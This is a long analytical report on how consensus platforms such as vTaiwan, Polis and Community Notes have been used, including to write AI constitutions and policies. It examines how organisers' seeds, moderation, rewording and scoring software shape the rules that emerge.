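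No law bound the government to the process, so vTaiwan relied on sympathetic officials. After the government changed in May 2016, no minister was responsible for vTaiwan until Tang took the post in October. Opposition legislators pressed the cabinet to continue it, and in July the premier declared that all substantial national issues should go through a process like vTaiwan. Two years later, MIT Technology Review found that the government used vTaiwan only for digital-economy issues. Kao thought vTaiwan should have tried pension and labour reform. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, described vTaiwan as "not a huge priority" and said it had come "close to death" at times.

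When GovLab asked whether vTaiwan could survive without Tang, Tang answered that the community ran itself. Tang attended only about one weekly meeting in ten, mainly made sure that the right officials came when the volunteers wanted them, and said that any minister with a role across departments could do the same. This is a fair answer to the charge that vTaiwan depended on one person, but it implies that the process needs such a minister. *Civic Technology and Its Role in Digital Democracy* (Liu and Chiang 2024), a report for Taiwan's digital ministry, found that partnerships between governments and civic-technology groups are generally vulnerable to shifts in political will.

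The supply of volunteers was uncertain too. In 2020 Tang described a weekly dinner from 7 to 11 p.m. and joked that physical space was the main constraint. In March 2024 the notes of one online meeting list four participants, and another meeting that month had no host. The group was also deciding how to spend the first money of its own, left over from a project funded by OpenAI.

The government had its own platform, Join, which opened a few months after vTaiwan. Anyone legally registered in Taiwan can file a petition there. If a petition attracts 5,000 signatures, an agency that has agreed to take part can accept or reject the proposal but must explain its decision point by point. Join also handles subjects of wider interest, such as a hospital in the far south or a fishing ban in a marine park. By 2018 nearly five million of Taiwan's 23 million people were using it. A network of trained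 civil servants had handled a further 60 cases by January 2020, using a procedure modelled largely on vTaiwan's.

Tang sees this as vTaiwan's success. In the GovLab interview, Tang described vTaiwan as the research arm and Join as the arm that puts ideas into use, and said that volunteers moved on to new experiments once the government had adopted an old one. Tang also argued that vTaiwan was meant to explore new issues and find a question that everyone could accept, never to pass laws, and that it left decisions to elected representatives. On that view, a count of laws is the wrong measure of vTaiwan, although its website still advertises one.

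The volunteers were less sure when they discussed the *Plurality* passage in 2024. One proposed saying that vTaiwan had grown into Join, which had secured the government's duty to respond but left vTaiwan's own role unclear. Another doubted that Join had grown out of vTaiwan, since the two had started at about the same time and Join resembled older petition sites abroad. According to Tang, Join took its petition and meeting procedures from vTaiwan but its discussion pages from an Icelandic site, which partly supports both views. vTaiwan has continued on a smaller scale, and in December 2024 it co-hosted a discussion of Taiwan's planned AI law.

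## Case reports: consensus tools used to write rules for AI

vTaiwan's consensus statements went to officials, who still had to draft a regulation. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) gave their selected statements a more direct use. They reworded them as instructions and trained a language model on them. Every decision about which statements to keep could therefore affect how the model behaved.

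### Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023

Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults through a survey company, balancing the sample by age, gender, income and region. They admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants recruited without this filter often submitted nonsense. The sample therefore probably overrepresented people with an interest in AI. The team thought the filter would introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT, but having heard of a product is a much less demanding requirement than having talked about it in the past month.

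The participants cast 38,252 votes. The table shows how their suggestions became a constitution.

| Stage | What remained | What determined the result |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements | CIP's staff |
| Cut at a group-aware consensus of 0.723 | Statements with 95 distinct ideas | The votes, and the length of the company's own constitution |
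| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | The research team |

Before the vote opened, the organisers wrote 21 seed statements, seven of them inspired by the company's constitution. They argue that the seeds probably made little difference, because 275 statements survived moderation and only the first few voters were more likely to see seeds than other people's suggestions. There is some reason to doubt this, because nine of the 21 seeds reappear in the final text, alone or merged with similar suggestions, and account for nine of its 75 principles. Five of those nine seeds came from the company's constitution.

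Participants might have proposed the same ideas without the seeds, since five of the nine had close counterparts among participants' own statements. Moderators also deleted duplicates, which could have removed further evidence that people arrived at these ideas independently. But participants had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own, or on every available statement if there were fewer than 30, so the very first participants had to vote on all 21 seeds before they could write anything. The team used seeds because, in pilots without them, people were often confused and wrote about things outside the project's scope. If seeds can change what people write that much, they may also influence which topics people think of.

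Moderation removed about three-quarters of the statements. According to Huang and colleagues, CIP moderated alone, using criteria the two organisations had set in advance. It rejected duplicates, nonsense and abuse, as well as statements that concerned a product's capabilities or could not be implemented through training. One rejected statement would have barred people with criminal records from using the AI. Another would have had the AI report illegal activity, which the team considered impossible for a chatbot that only writes text. For a model that can send messages on its own, the same suggestion would be an ordinary and quite contentious rule of conduct. The team acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree with its decisions.

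Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, the product of the estimated agreement rates in the two groups. The scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in the company's constitution and accepted public statements from the top of the ranking until they contained the same number. It wanted the two texts to be similar in length and density because it did not know how well the training method would work with a very different one. This was sensible for the experiment, but the resulting threshold of 0.723 was not based on anyone's view of how much agreement a rule needs. If the company's text had contained more ideas, the public constitution would have included statements with lower scores.

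The threshold was demanding. With two groups, a score of 0.723 corresponds to 85% agreement in each, or to 100% in one and about 72% in the other. A statement with the median score, equivalent to about 84% agreement in each group, failed. Chance could easily have decided such close cases. If every vote went to a surviving statement, each surviving statement received an average of 139 votes. If those votes were split evenly between the groups, the standard error of a score near the threshold is about 0.05, or twice the distance between the threshold and the median.

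After the selection, three researchers independently merged similar statements and settled their differences by discussion. For example, they combined four suggestions into the principle "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic." The participants had voted on the separate suggestions but not on the merged sentences. The researchers were also unsure whether to merge at all. Repetition might only mean that people had not seen each other's suggestions, but keeping the duplicates would have given popular ideas more weight in training.

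Huang and colleagues give two opposing statements as examples of those that failed for lack of agreement between the groups. One asked the AI to "prioritize the interests of the collective or common good over individual preferences or rights". The other asked it to "prioritize personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Both were seeds, so the organisers had written the project's main example of public disagreement. They had marked eight seeds in all as potentially controversial, including statements on free speech, marginalised communities and support for democracy. None of the eight appears in the final text, although one was about conspiracy theories and a principle in the final text discourages expanding on them. Nine of the 13 other seeds survived.

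Some principles on the list still conflicted, despite the requirement for agreement across groups. One favours answers that "go along with the flow of conversation and questions without filter", while another favours the answer that is "least scary". These conflict when a user asks for a horror story, and Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public text alongside the company's 58 principles and estimates that about half of the concepts and values overlap. The seed statements could explain only a small part of the overlap. The public text emphasizes impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities more than the company's principles do. It lacks the company's rules against giving the impression of medical, legal or financial expertise, and a seed statement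 on professional advice did not make the final list.

The model trained on the public text showed less social bias than the model trained on the company's text in all nine categories of a standard test, and performed about equally well in language and mathematics. The team did not train a third model on statements chosen from the same votes by another rule, so the result does not show whether group-aware consensus made any difference.

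### Policies for medical advice, war and vaccines

In the Anthropic project, people combined the selected statements by hand. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues gave much of that work to a language model and asked the public to vote on the finished text. They tested the method on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, wars and conflicts, and information about vaccines. Each run took about two weeks and cost roughly $10,000 in payments to participants.

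A run began with 250 to 300 Americans on the Remesh platform. They read background material, answered open questions and voted on some of one another's answers. Software predicted the missing votes. The team then scored each answer by max-min agreement, which is the lowest level of agreement in any group. The groups were based on age, gender, religion, race, education and political party.

GPT-4 summarised the highest-scoring answers to each question and drafted policy clauses from them. The team gave it two examples of good clauses, one of which began "Maintain the highest epistemic standards". These examples could influence the result much as seed statements do, though the team showed them to GPT-4 rather than to the public.

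The software then looked for the public answer that best supported each clause. GPT-4 rated the strength of that support from 0 to 1, and the software multiplied the rating by the answer's max-min agreement to score the clause. For example, one clause was that the AI should link to reputable medical sources. Its supporting answer had a max-min agreement of 0.6 and GPT-4 rated the support at 0.8, so the clause scored 0.48. A run typically produced 30 to 40 ranked clauses, from which the facilitators picked 7 to 15 that they considered diverse, coherent and well supported.

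A judgment of this kind was unavoidable, because contradictory answers could have similar levels of agreement. One question was how an AI should respond when medical opinion on a vaccine is divided. The software estimated that 55% of the 273 participants agreed that the AI should give users all available information, and that 55% agreed that it should avoid the topic and leave it to professionals. If both estimates are right, at least a tenth of the participants agreed with both answers. Under the final policy, the AI should present a range of evidence. That clause had the support of 64% of the public, one of the lowest figures for any clause in the three policies.

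Experts from the facilitators' personal networks then suggested improvements. An early draft of the medical policy referred to "trusted sources" without defining them. After a doctor objected, the team added a ranking of sources, from medical societies' guidelines down to individual doctors' opinions. This clause, which came from an expert rather than from public agreement, won 64% support, compared with 81% for a clause requiring the AI to make clear that it is not a doctor.

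A second group of 250 to 300 people commented on the revised policy and gave reasons for and against it. The facilitators revised it again, and 1,000 new participants voted on the result.

| Topic | Support overall | Lowest support in any group |
|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% (women, Black people, non-religious people, and people with no education beyond high school) |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% (members of non-Christian religions) |
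| Vaccines | 78% | 72% (Republicans) |

This final vote is stronger evidence of support than the Anthropic project produced, because people judged the actual wording. The 72% support among Republicans for a policy on vaccines is notable. But the voters had no rival policy to choose from, and experts working alone, or a team that started from the most popular answers, might have written one that won as much support. The percentages also depend on when people are asked, since each policy gained support after participants had considered its clauses one by one.

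Konya and colleagues proposed a formula that could have tested how much the selection rule mattered:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\, s_j^{\beta}\, a_{ij}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha(b_i-a_{ij})}\, s_j^{\beta}}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of group $j$ that agrees with answer $i$, $b_i$ is the lowest such share, and $s_j$ is the group's share of the population. The number $\alpha$ sets how much extra weight the less supportive groups receive, and $\beta$ sets how much a group's size matters. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups, and 90% of one and 60% of the other agree with an answer. With $\alpha$ at 0, the score is 75%, the same as overall agreement. With $\alpha$ at 5, it drops to about 65%, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches 60%, which is max-min agreement. The team used only max-min agreement in the three runs. Scoring the answers with several values of $\alpha$ would have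 shown which ones depended on that choice.

They also acknowledge that their method does not directly handle questions that someone has to decide even though no consensus exists. For these, they suggest other measures, such as a simple count of approvals.

### Taiwan: consultations on AI ethics and the AI Basic Act

vTaiwan has used Polis mainly to find disagreements about AI that people could then discuss in person. In 2023 it worked with the British think tank Chatham House as one of ten teams in OpenAI's programme on democratic input to AI, the same programme in which Konya and colleagues took part. It asked how an AI should treat subjects on which laws and cultures differ, such as LGBTQ rights.

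The organisers presented the results at a public meeting, which is transcribed in vTaiwan's *9/24 逐字稿整理*. 188 people had cast more than 4,500 votes on 75 statements. The organisers had written 30 of these (40%) as seeds, compared with 8% in the Anthropic project if its 275 statements include the seeds. Polis found three opinion groups. More than 70% of participants agreed with each of the top five statements, which one of the hosts described as fairly neutral. They included calls for developers to remain neutral and open, and to keep customers' data out of training.

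The hosts devoted the meeting to statements with less agreement. Thirty-two percent of voters had passed on whether a chatbot in China should filter out politically sensitive words. A participant from a human rights group said she had skipped many statements because her answer would depend on conditions they did not mention. Someone who passes may therefore have a definite but qualified opinion.

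The organisers invited OpenAI to the meeting, partly to counter suspicion that the programme was only for show. The company sent nobody, though it joined the British team's round table. The organisers planned to report to OpenAI in October and hoped that AI companies would one day respond to the public as ministries had in earlier vTaiwan cases.

The December 2024 consultation concerned a planned law, the AI Basic Act. According to vTaiwan's planning notes, the consultation grew out of a doctoral student's research on how deliberation with digital tools affects participants. The student planned to publish the results in a set of policy recommendations by the Taiwan Network Information Center, which co-hosted the event. Early plans included a random sample of the population, but people signed up for the workshop themselves.

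Yang and Bachmann report that 104 people voted online and that Polis divided them into five opinion groups, averaging about 21 people each. ChatGPT summarised how the groups differed. The organisers took the five most divisive statements to a workshop attended by 44 people, some of whom had not voted online. Attendees rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) before and after discussing it. The table compares four of the statements with the law parliament later passed, as summarised in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence Basic Act*.

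| Statement | Change at the workshop | Related content of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data | Average fell from −0.03 to −0.34 | Transparency is a guiding principle |
| The market should deal with AI's impact on industry | 30% changed their rating, and opinions remained almost as far apart | Subsidies, tax incentives and training |
| Governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes | Average rose from −0.17 to 0.69 | Fairness and non-discrimination are guiding principles |
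| Developers must be accountable for harm from AI content | Opinions moved slightly closer together | Accountability is a guiding principle |

Opinion on stereotypes clearly changed during the discussion. But there was no comparison group, and attendees could see the votes as they came in, so some may have followed the majority. On disclosure, the spread of opinion narrowed by a quarter as the average moved further against the statement. Ranking statements by consensus would have put these topics at the bottom, although they include some of the main choices lawmakers have to make about AI.

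The overlap with the Act is weak evidence of influence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *opened public consultation on draft of basic law on artificial intelligence*, the government published a draft on 15 July 2024 and closed its own consultation on 13 September, three months before the workshop. That draft already contained fundamental principles. The Ministry of Digital Affairs describes consultations with industry, government and academia during the drafting, as well as expert meetings, but does not attribute any part of the law to vTaiwan in its summary.

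Parliament passed the finished Act on 23 December 2025. Tseng and Cheng's *The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act is promulgated and enters into force* dates its entry into force to 14 January 2026. The Act is general and has only 20 clauses, according to Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia*. Li and Hsiung's *AI Watch* points out that it places no obligations on private companies. The statements on disclosure and accountability both called for duties on companies or developers, whereas the Act's principles of transparency and accountability guide the government. The workshop's movement against compulsory disclosure fits the final law, but the lack of such a duty could have many other explanations.

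Audrey Tang made a stronger claim for Taiwan's alignment assemblies on AI, calling them "pivotal in shaping AI policy" in a transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The first assembly used Polis to explore opposing views of chatbots. Such events may well change how officials think without visibly affecting the wording of any policy, but this influence is very hard to verify.

### Testing the selection rule on the same votes

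These reports cannot show which selection rule works best. The Anthropic participants proposed general rules for a chatbot, the Remesh participants studied one topic at a time, and the Taiwanese volunteers discussed a law. The organisers also recruited, moderated and edited differently. Any of these differences could explain why one project produced a more specific or more popular text than another.

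A fair test would apply several selection rules to the same votes. Huang and colleagues have published the Anthropic data, so a researcher could rank the 275 statements by total agreement, again accept statements until they contain 95 ideas, and count how many principles change. The two lists would probably share many principles, since most statements had broad support in both groups. If the lists were nearly identical, the project would be good evidence that Americans agree on many rules for chatbots, but not that a bridging algorithm is needed to find them. A new sample of people could then vote on the complete lists without knowing which selection rule had produced each one.

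### Developers' rules now in force

Anthropic selected one principle from the public constitution rather than adopting all of it. When the company announced the experiment in October 2023, Claude still followed principles that Anthropic employees had chosen. With Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic added the principle from the experiment, which concerns respect for disability rights.

Anthropic does not mention a public vote in its account of the 2026 constitution that replaced this list. OpenAI's 2025 exercise on its Model Spec used rankings of sample answers rather than votes on statements.

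## Records of 119 Polis conversations: the power of organisers and software

In the Anthropic project, staff wrote the first statements, rejected about three-quarters of the suggestions and decided how far down the ranking to go. Gelauff's study of Polis records, published in August 2026, shows how often organisers elsewhere make similar choices and how the software adds to the effect of those choices.

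Gelauff searched the web for traces of Polis conversations and downloaded the data behind them. Removing duplicates left 271 conversations with 8.6 million votes. The main analysis covers 119 of them. It omits 94 conversations with fewer than 100 voters, 50 without a single clear period of activity, and eight others, including two because of doubts about the votes. The 119 contain about 6.5 million votes cast while the consultations were running. One German conversation, which the left-wing movement Aufstehen held in 2018, accounts for two million of those. The median conversation had 332 participants, 128 statements and 11 days of voting.

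Nobody keeps a public index of Polis conversations, so the collection includes only those whose organisers published a report that Gelauff could find. One Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of the 119. Organisers chose their own topics, participants and settings, so any of these could explain why two kinds of conversation turn out differently, and the records alone cannot show which.

### Four minutes and 28 votes

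The median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of 239 seconds, or one vote every eight or nine seconds. About 16% of participants wrote a statement. Only 8.5% came back after a break of an hour or more, though the true share may be higher because Polis recognises people by a browser cookie.

People took about 10% longer to vote when they disagreed with the majority than when they agreed with it, so they were not simply clicking at random. Gelauff found this pattern in 153 of the 155 conversations checked. But a vote took only eight or nine seconds, so the difference was less than a second, which gave people little extra time to think through a rule for an AI.

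The share of a conversation that these votes covered depended heavily on the conversation's size. Gelauff distinguishes "exhaustible" conversations, in which participants tended to answer nearly everything available to them, from open-ended ones.

| | Exhaustible | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 48 | 64 |
| Statements in the median conversation | 85 | 208 |
| Votes in the median first session | 33 | 27 |
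| Available statements answered by the median participant | 93% | 15% |
| Participants' statements rejected, all conversations pooled | 48% | 45% |
| Participants' statements rejected, median conversation | 14% | 30% |

Participants spent the same time in both kinds of conversation but cast more votes in the smaller kind. Gelauff suggests that people may try to finish a list when they can see the end. This is plausible, but the exhaustible conversations also had fewer participants, who may have cared more about the topic. Across all the conversations, those with 10% more statements had about 2% more votes per person, which does not suggest that long lists put people off. An organiser could test the idea by randomly giving participants in the same consultation a short or a long list.

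The difference in coverage matters for a set of AI principles, whatever its cause. In an exhaustible conversation, most participants judge nearly every proposed rule. In an open-ended one, each person judges about a seventh of them, so the organiser and the software have much more influence over which rules people consider.

### The wording of the question

The organiser first chooses the prompt. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Prompt*, a page of advice from the developers, the prompt sets the frame, scope and tone of what people submit. The developers recommend open questions. DemocracyNext's *Checklist for choosing and wording the Assembly question* (2023), written for citizens' assemblies, advises against yes-or-no questions and against combining two questions in one.

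vTaiwan's question about whether UberX should obey the same laws as taxis did not follow this advice. Moats and Tseng, who traced the statements, votes and groups day by day, think this wording may already have made two opposing camps more likely. They suggest "how should uber be regulated, if at all?" as an alternative, but admit that the answers would have been harder to turn into policy.

Polis sorted participants into four opinion groups on the first official day, 15 July 2015, but into only two by the third. Slightly after the division into two, participants began to write about whether Uber was better than a taxi, and the groups came to look simply pro-Uber and anti-Uber. Moats and Tseng therefore suspect that showing people two separate camps may have hardened the divide, but they accept that the groups may equally have reflected a split that was already forming.

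Their own map, which links participants to the statements they agreed with, shows a good deal of overlap between the groups. Many people in the anti-Uber group liked its low prices, and many in the pro-Uber group wanted compulsory insurance. But the map leaves out disagreements, so it probably understates how far apart the groups were. A Polis data scientist also recalculated the daily groups later, so they may differ from those that participants saw.

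A consultation on AI could go the same way. "Should chatbots give medical advice?" invites statements for and against, while "What should a chatbot do when someone describes symptoms?" invites conditions, such as naming its sources or telling the person when to call an ambulance. Those conditions would make more useful principles. Even an open prompt contains assumptions. Anthropic's invitation to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" left little room for the view that the company should not offer a chatbot.

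### Seed statements

Gelauff counts a statement as a seed if the organiser wrote it before participants began voting on one another's statements. The median organiser prepared 23 seeds, and one prepared 142. Seeds made up 17.6% of all statements at the end of the median conversation, and 77% in one conversation.

Participants agreed with seed statements less often than with each other's. The table covers statements with at least seven votes from people other than the author.

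| Author of the statement | Share that won majority agreement |
|---|---|
| Organiser, before the conversation | 70% |
| Organiser, during the conversation | 82% |
| Participant | 84% |

This result would be surprising if organisers were using seeds to get their own views approved. *Seed Comments*, an older page of Polis documentation, recommends seeds on both sides of an issue, and statements that organisers write to divide people will naturally lose more votes. The participants' figure also covers only the statements that organisers approved. Gelauff suggests that people who had just seen many agreeable statements may have written agreeable ones themselves. The records are consistent with all these explanations.

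About 82% of statements with ten or more votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Majority support for a proposed AI rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule stands out from the others.

Seeds can influence the result even when participants vote them down. *Facilitating a Polis Conversation*, a practitioner's notes, compares them to chalk lines on a playing field, because people infer from them which topics are allowed. The notes recommend leaving gaps for participants to fill. If all 23 seeds in a consultation on chatbots concern honesty, bias and privacy, someone who stays for four minutes may never consider whether a chatbot should claim to have feelings. The final list would then lack a principle on the subject, even though nobody had voted against one.

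An organiser can share the choice of topics with others. Extinction Rebellion UK took the seeds, or opening statements, for a consultation on water from the conclusions of small groups at an assembly. According to its *Methodology*, mydem0cracy.ca, a Canadian consultation on electoral reform, took its seeds from MPs' reports on town hall meetings. In both cases the people who ran the software did not have to invent the seeds, but they still had to decide whose meetings to draw on.

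Organisers also add statements while a conversation is running. In Gelauff's records, 61% did so, with a median of nine additions. Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, explain that experienced facilitators use such statements to test possible consensus. They also had Claude write candidate statements from a summary of an earlier conversation in Kentucky, such as "Our differences make us stronger together." Nobody voted on Claude's statements, and the paper leaves open what share of the statements a model should be allowed to write.

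A facilitator can reasonably test a possible compromise. But an organiser who keeps trying new wordings until one does well in every group is more likely to find a consensus than one who tries once. The published principle would then have real public support, but its wording, and perhaps the idea, would have come from the organiser.

### Approving, rejecting and rewording

Of the 115 conversations whose moderation setting Gelauff could determine, 59 used strict moderation, which hides a statement until the organiser approves it. In the other 56, statements appeared immediately and the organiser could remove them later.

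Participants submitted 37,366 statements to the 112 conversations in the first table, and organisers rejected 16,926 of them, or 45%. The median rejection rate was only 14% among exhaustible conversations and 30% among open-ended ones. The pooled rate is higher because it weights every statement equally, so a few huge conversations dominate it, whereas the median weights every conversation equally. For example, if nine consultations each received 50 statements and rejected five, and a tenth received 5,000 and rejected 2,500, the pooled rate would be 47% but the median would be 10%.

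The pooled figure describes what happened to the average statement, and the median describes what a typical organiser did. Large consultations may reject more because people repeat one another more often, but the records don't include reasons, so they don't show whether a statement was rejected as a duplicate or as an unwelcome opinion.

Organisers neither approved nor rejected another 17% of the statements, and under strict moderation these never appeared. Only about 45% of all submitted statements received a vote from anyone but their author.

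Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that organisers had rejected after at least ten votes from other participants with statements from the same conversations that had the same number of votes. Agreement with the rejected statements was 9.3 percentage points lower. Most of this gap came from passes, which were 6.7 points higher, while the 2.6-point difference in disagreement could be due to chance. Organisers therefore seem to have removed statements that participants found confusing or irrelevant more than ones they opposed. But this sample is less than a tenth of the rejected statements, and those that organisers rejected before anyone voted on them could be quite different.

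Polis does not let organisers edit a statement, so to change one they have to reject it and submit a new version. The Computational Democracy Project's *Moderation* recommends this when a statement combines two ideas. Gelauff looked for signs of the practice in the statements that organisers added during conversations. Nearly 10% closely resembled something a participant had already written, while only 0.2% resembled something a participant wrote afterwards. Coincidence should produce about as many matches with later statements as with earlier ones, so most of the matches with earlier statements are probably rewordings. Gelauff found at least one match in 26 of the 70 conversations that could be checked.

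The Uber consultation shows how rewording a statement can change its meaning. Moats and Tseng count 196 statements and list 145 of them with their authors and moderation status. The moderator removed 65 of the 145. Of the 80 that remained, 44 came from the moderator's own account, and many of these reworded a participant's statement. One participant had written that the government should control the individual profiles of all drivers. The moderator's version covered only Uber drivers.

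Several other participants complained at length that the government had failed to enforce the law against Uber. The moderator removed their statements and, Moats and Tseng think, probably replaced them with a shorter one. The shorter statement was that the government should try to suspend Uber's business and that citizens did not have to express their opinions on the matter. It combined two ideas and received more disagree votes than any other statement. Participants who voted against it may have been rejecting the second idea, which none of the removed complaints had stated so bluntly.

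Much of the wording that vTaiwan reported as public agreement came from the organisers. At least three of the six suggestions on Tang's slides closely match statements from the moderator's account: fair rules in place of protection for vested interests, registration details on display in the car, and drivers' freedom to join several companies. So do three of the four statements that Tang used to characterise the two groups. The ideas did not all start with the moderator, whose statement about displaying registration details reworked one that a participant had submitted 14 minutes earlier.

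Rewording could weaken an AI principle in the same way. If an organiser changed "The AI should not store conversations" to "The AI should not store children's conversations", the new version would probably win more support. A much narrower rule would then enter the constitution with public approval, and nobody would have voted on the original.

The closing date for submissions also matters. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* points out that statements submitted in the last days of a conversation get few votes, and suggests closing submissions before voting ends. This gives late statements a fairer test, but people who arrive after the deadline can't add new ones. In a long consultation on AI, they might include anyone reacting to an incident in that week's news.

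### What the software adds

After ten votes, as explained earlier, a statement that everyone agreed with is 121 times as likely to be shown next as one that everyone disagreed with, other things being equal. By the same formula, a statement that split its first ten voters evenly has less than a third of the priority of one they all agreed with. The formula partly compensates by favouring statements that separate the groups.

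In an exhaustible conversation, most participants get through nearly the whole list, so this mainly affects the order in which they see the statements. In an open-ended one, it affects which statements they vote on at all. People would keep seeing "The AI should be polite", while a rule on whether a chatbot may share political opinions could be shown less often if the early votes on it were divided. The organiser would then have plenty of votes on the first statement but too few on the second to know how each group saw it.

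People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* presents the published formula as a good example of openness and quotes Polis co-founder Colin Megill: "We will know exactly what gets recommended". Yet the bug mentioned earlier gave every statement the same priority for 16 months, from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff could establish this because the code is public, but someone still has to look for such errors.

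The bug may be useful for research. If participants agreed less with seeds than with each other's statements even while every statement had the same priority, favourable routing could not be the main reason for the gap. Gelauff proposes this comparison but has not carried it out. It would be better evidence than most of the other records because organisers did not choose the change, though the topics and participants of 2025 and 2026 may differ from those of earlier years.

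A smaller distortion comes from the automatic agree vote that Polis records for the author of each statement. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their opinions of 6,980 statements they had submitted, and predicted that they would disagree with 18.5% of them. Some of these predictions must be wrong, but people may well submit a view they reject to see how others respond. The extra vote rarely matters in a large group, but if four members of a small group split evenly on a proposed AI rule, adding the author's automatic vote raises the group's estimated agreement from 0.50 to 0.57.

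The opinion groups are a larger source of uncertainty, since Polis builds each recalculation on the one before. Gelauff recomputed the number of groups from the final votes alone, keeping the other rules the same. The number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, going up in 33 and down in nine. Polis found five groups in three conversations, while Gelauff found five in 12 conversations. Gelauff claims only that the same votes can support either number, not that the new numbers are more correct.

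Because extra groups lower a statement's score, changing the number of groups can decide whether an AI principle passes. Ignoring smoothing, a rule with 90% support in every group would have met the Anthropic project's threshold of 0.723 with two or three groups but failed with four. A cautious organiser would recompute the groups after voting ends and mark the principles that pass under only one of the groupings.

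### The case for seeds and moderation

Seed statements give the first participants something to vote on, and moderation saves time for everyone who comes later. If 1,000 people each have to vote "pass" on one nonsensical statement, together they cast as many votes as 36 median participants do in a first session. Wright lists the many repetitive and off-topic statements in unmoderated conversations as a barrier to taking part.

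Accepting fewer statements also gives better evidence on each one, because each gets more votes. The median conversation in Gelauff's records had about 79 votes per statement. If an organiser accepted twice as many statements, and the relationship across conversations between statements and votes per person held, each person would cast about 14% more votes and the average would fall to about 45 per statement. If there are several opinion groups, the smallest may contribute only a dozen or so of those votes.

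These are good reasons to moderate, but they do not justify any particular rejection. Small and colleagues warn that seeding and moderation "run the risk of silencing voices or biasing results". The Computational Democracy Project says that Polis will work without moderation, so an organiser has some choice about how much to remove. Removing gibberish is easy to defend, but rejecting a proposed AI rule because the developer considers it impractical is a policy decision, and participants receive no notice of it.

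### Records that an organiser could publish

The standard Polis export already includes the rejected statements and the votes on them. It lacks most of the information about when and why things happened. The Computational Democracy Project recommends having basic moderation rules and releasing the full export afterwards. The Crowd Wisdom Project, which runs its own Polis site, publishes a policy that covers grounds for removal and states that its founder is one of the moderators. To let outsiders check a list of AI principles, an organiser could publish:

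- the prompt, the invitation that people received, and earlier drafts of both
- the author and origin of every seed
- the moderation rules, with a date that shows they came before the vote
- the time of each rejection and the reason for it, with a link to any reworded version
- every change of settings, including when submissions closed and whether seeds came up first
- the software version and a log of which statements each participant saw
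- the opinion groups at each recalculation, and the groups recomputed from the final votes

In a small consultation, a log of what each person saw could help identify participants, so the organiser might share it only with an independent auditor.

Even complete records would not show what participants would have chosen with different seed statements. An organiser could test this by randomly dividing participants between two conversations with the same prompt and moderation rules but separate sets of seed statements. Principles that ranked near the top in both would be hard to attribute to the seed statements.

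## Records of Community Notes: what passes a bridging rule in daily use

Community Notes has applied a bridging rule continuously since 2022, whereas a Polis conversation usually closes after days or weeks. X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code, so outside researchers can see which notes pass and can rerun the scoring with some raters left out.

### Few notes appear, and most appear late

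About one in ten proposed notes ever appears under a post. Purnell (2026) counted 423,915 notes that people and AI programs wrote between September 2025 and March 2026, in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. Of these, 9.6% qualified to appear, raters rejected 4%, and 79% still had the status "Needs More Ratings". Most of the rest were too new to have a status. The share that qualifies has fallen from a peak of 13.1% in March 2024, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*.

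A shortage of raters explains part of this. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that contributors submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. But the name "Needs More Ratings" is misleading, because X also leaves this status on notes with plenty of ratings if their support comes mostly from one side. Purnell separated the two cases for AI-written notes and found that 7,040 of the 22,499 with this status lacked ratings, while the other two-thirds had failed a filter for one-sided support.

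Half of the human-written notes that reached a verdict did so within 6.3 hours of being written. That figure excludes the time it takes someone to notice the post and write the note. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours between a post and the display of its note, while a typical post collects half of its reposts in about six hours.

In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured what is lost through this delay. They tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a note. They compared each of these with posts on which someone had proposed a note but none had qualified, weighted to match its earlier reposts, likes, replies and views. The table shows the estimated change 48 hours after a note appeared.

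| | Change in growth after the note appeared | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The totals fell much less because most of the activity came before the note. Notes that appeared within 12 hours of the post cut its total reposts by about 25%, while those that took more than 47 hours made almost no difference. Notes also shortened the chains of people reposting from one another, even compared with posts that gained a similar number of reposts. This suggests that notes affect people who see a post second-hand more than they affect the author's own followers.

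Posts whose notes failed may have been less misleading, which would make them a poor comparison. But the results changed little when the team limited the comparison to posts whose unpublished notes had scored well. The effect on engagement is therefore well supported, although people who stop sharing a claim may still believe it.

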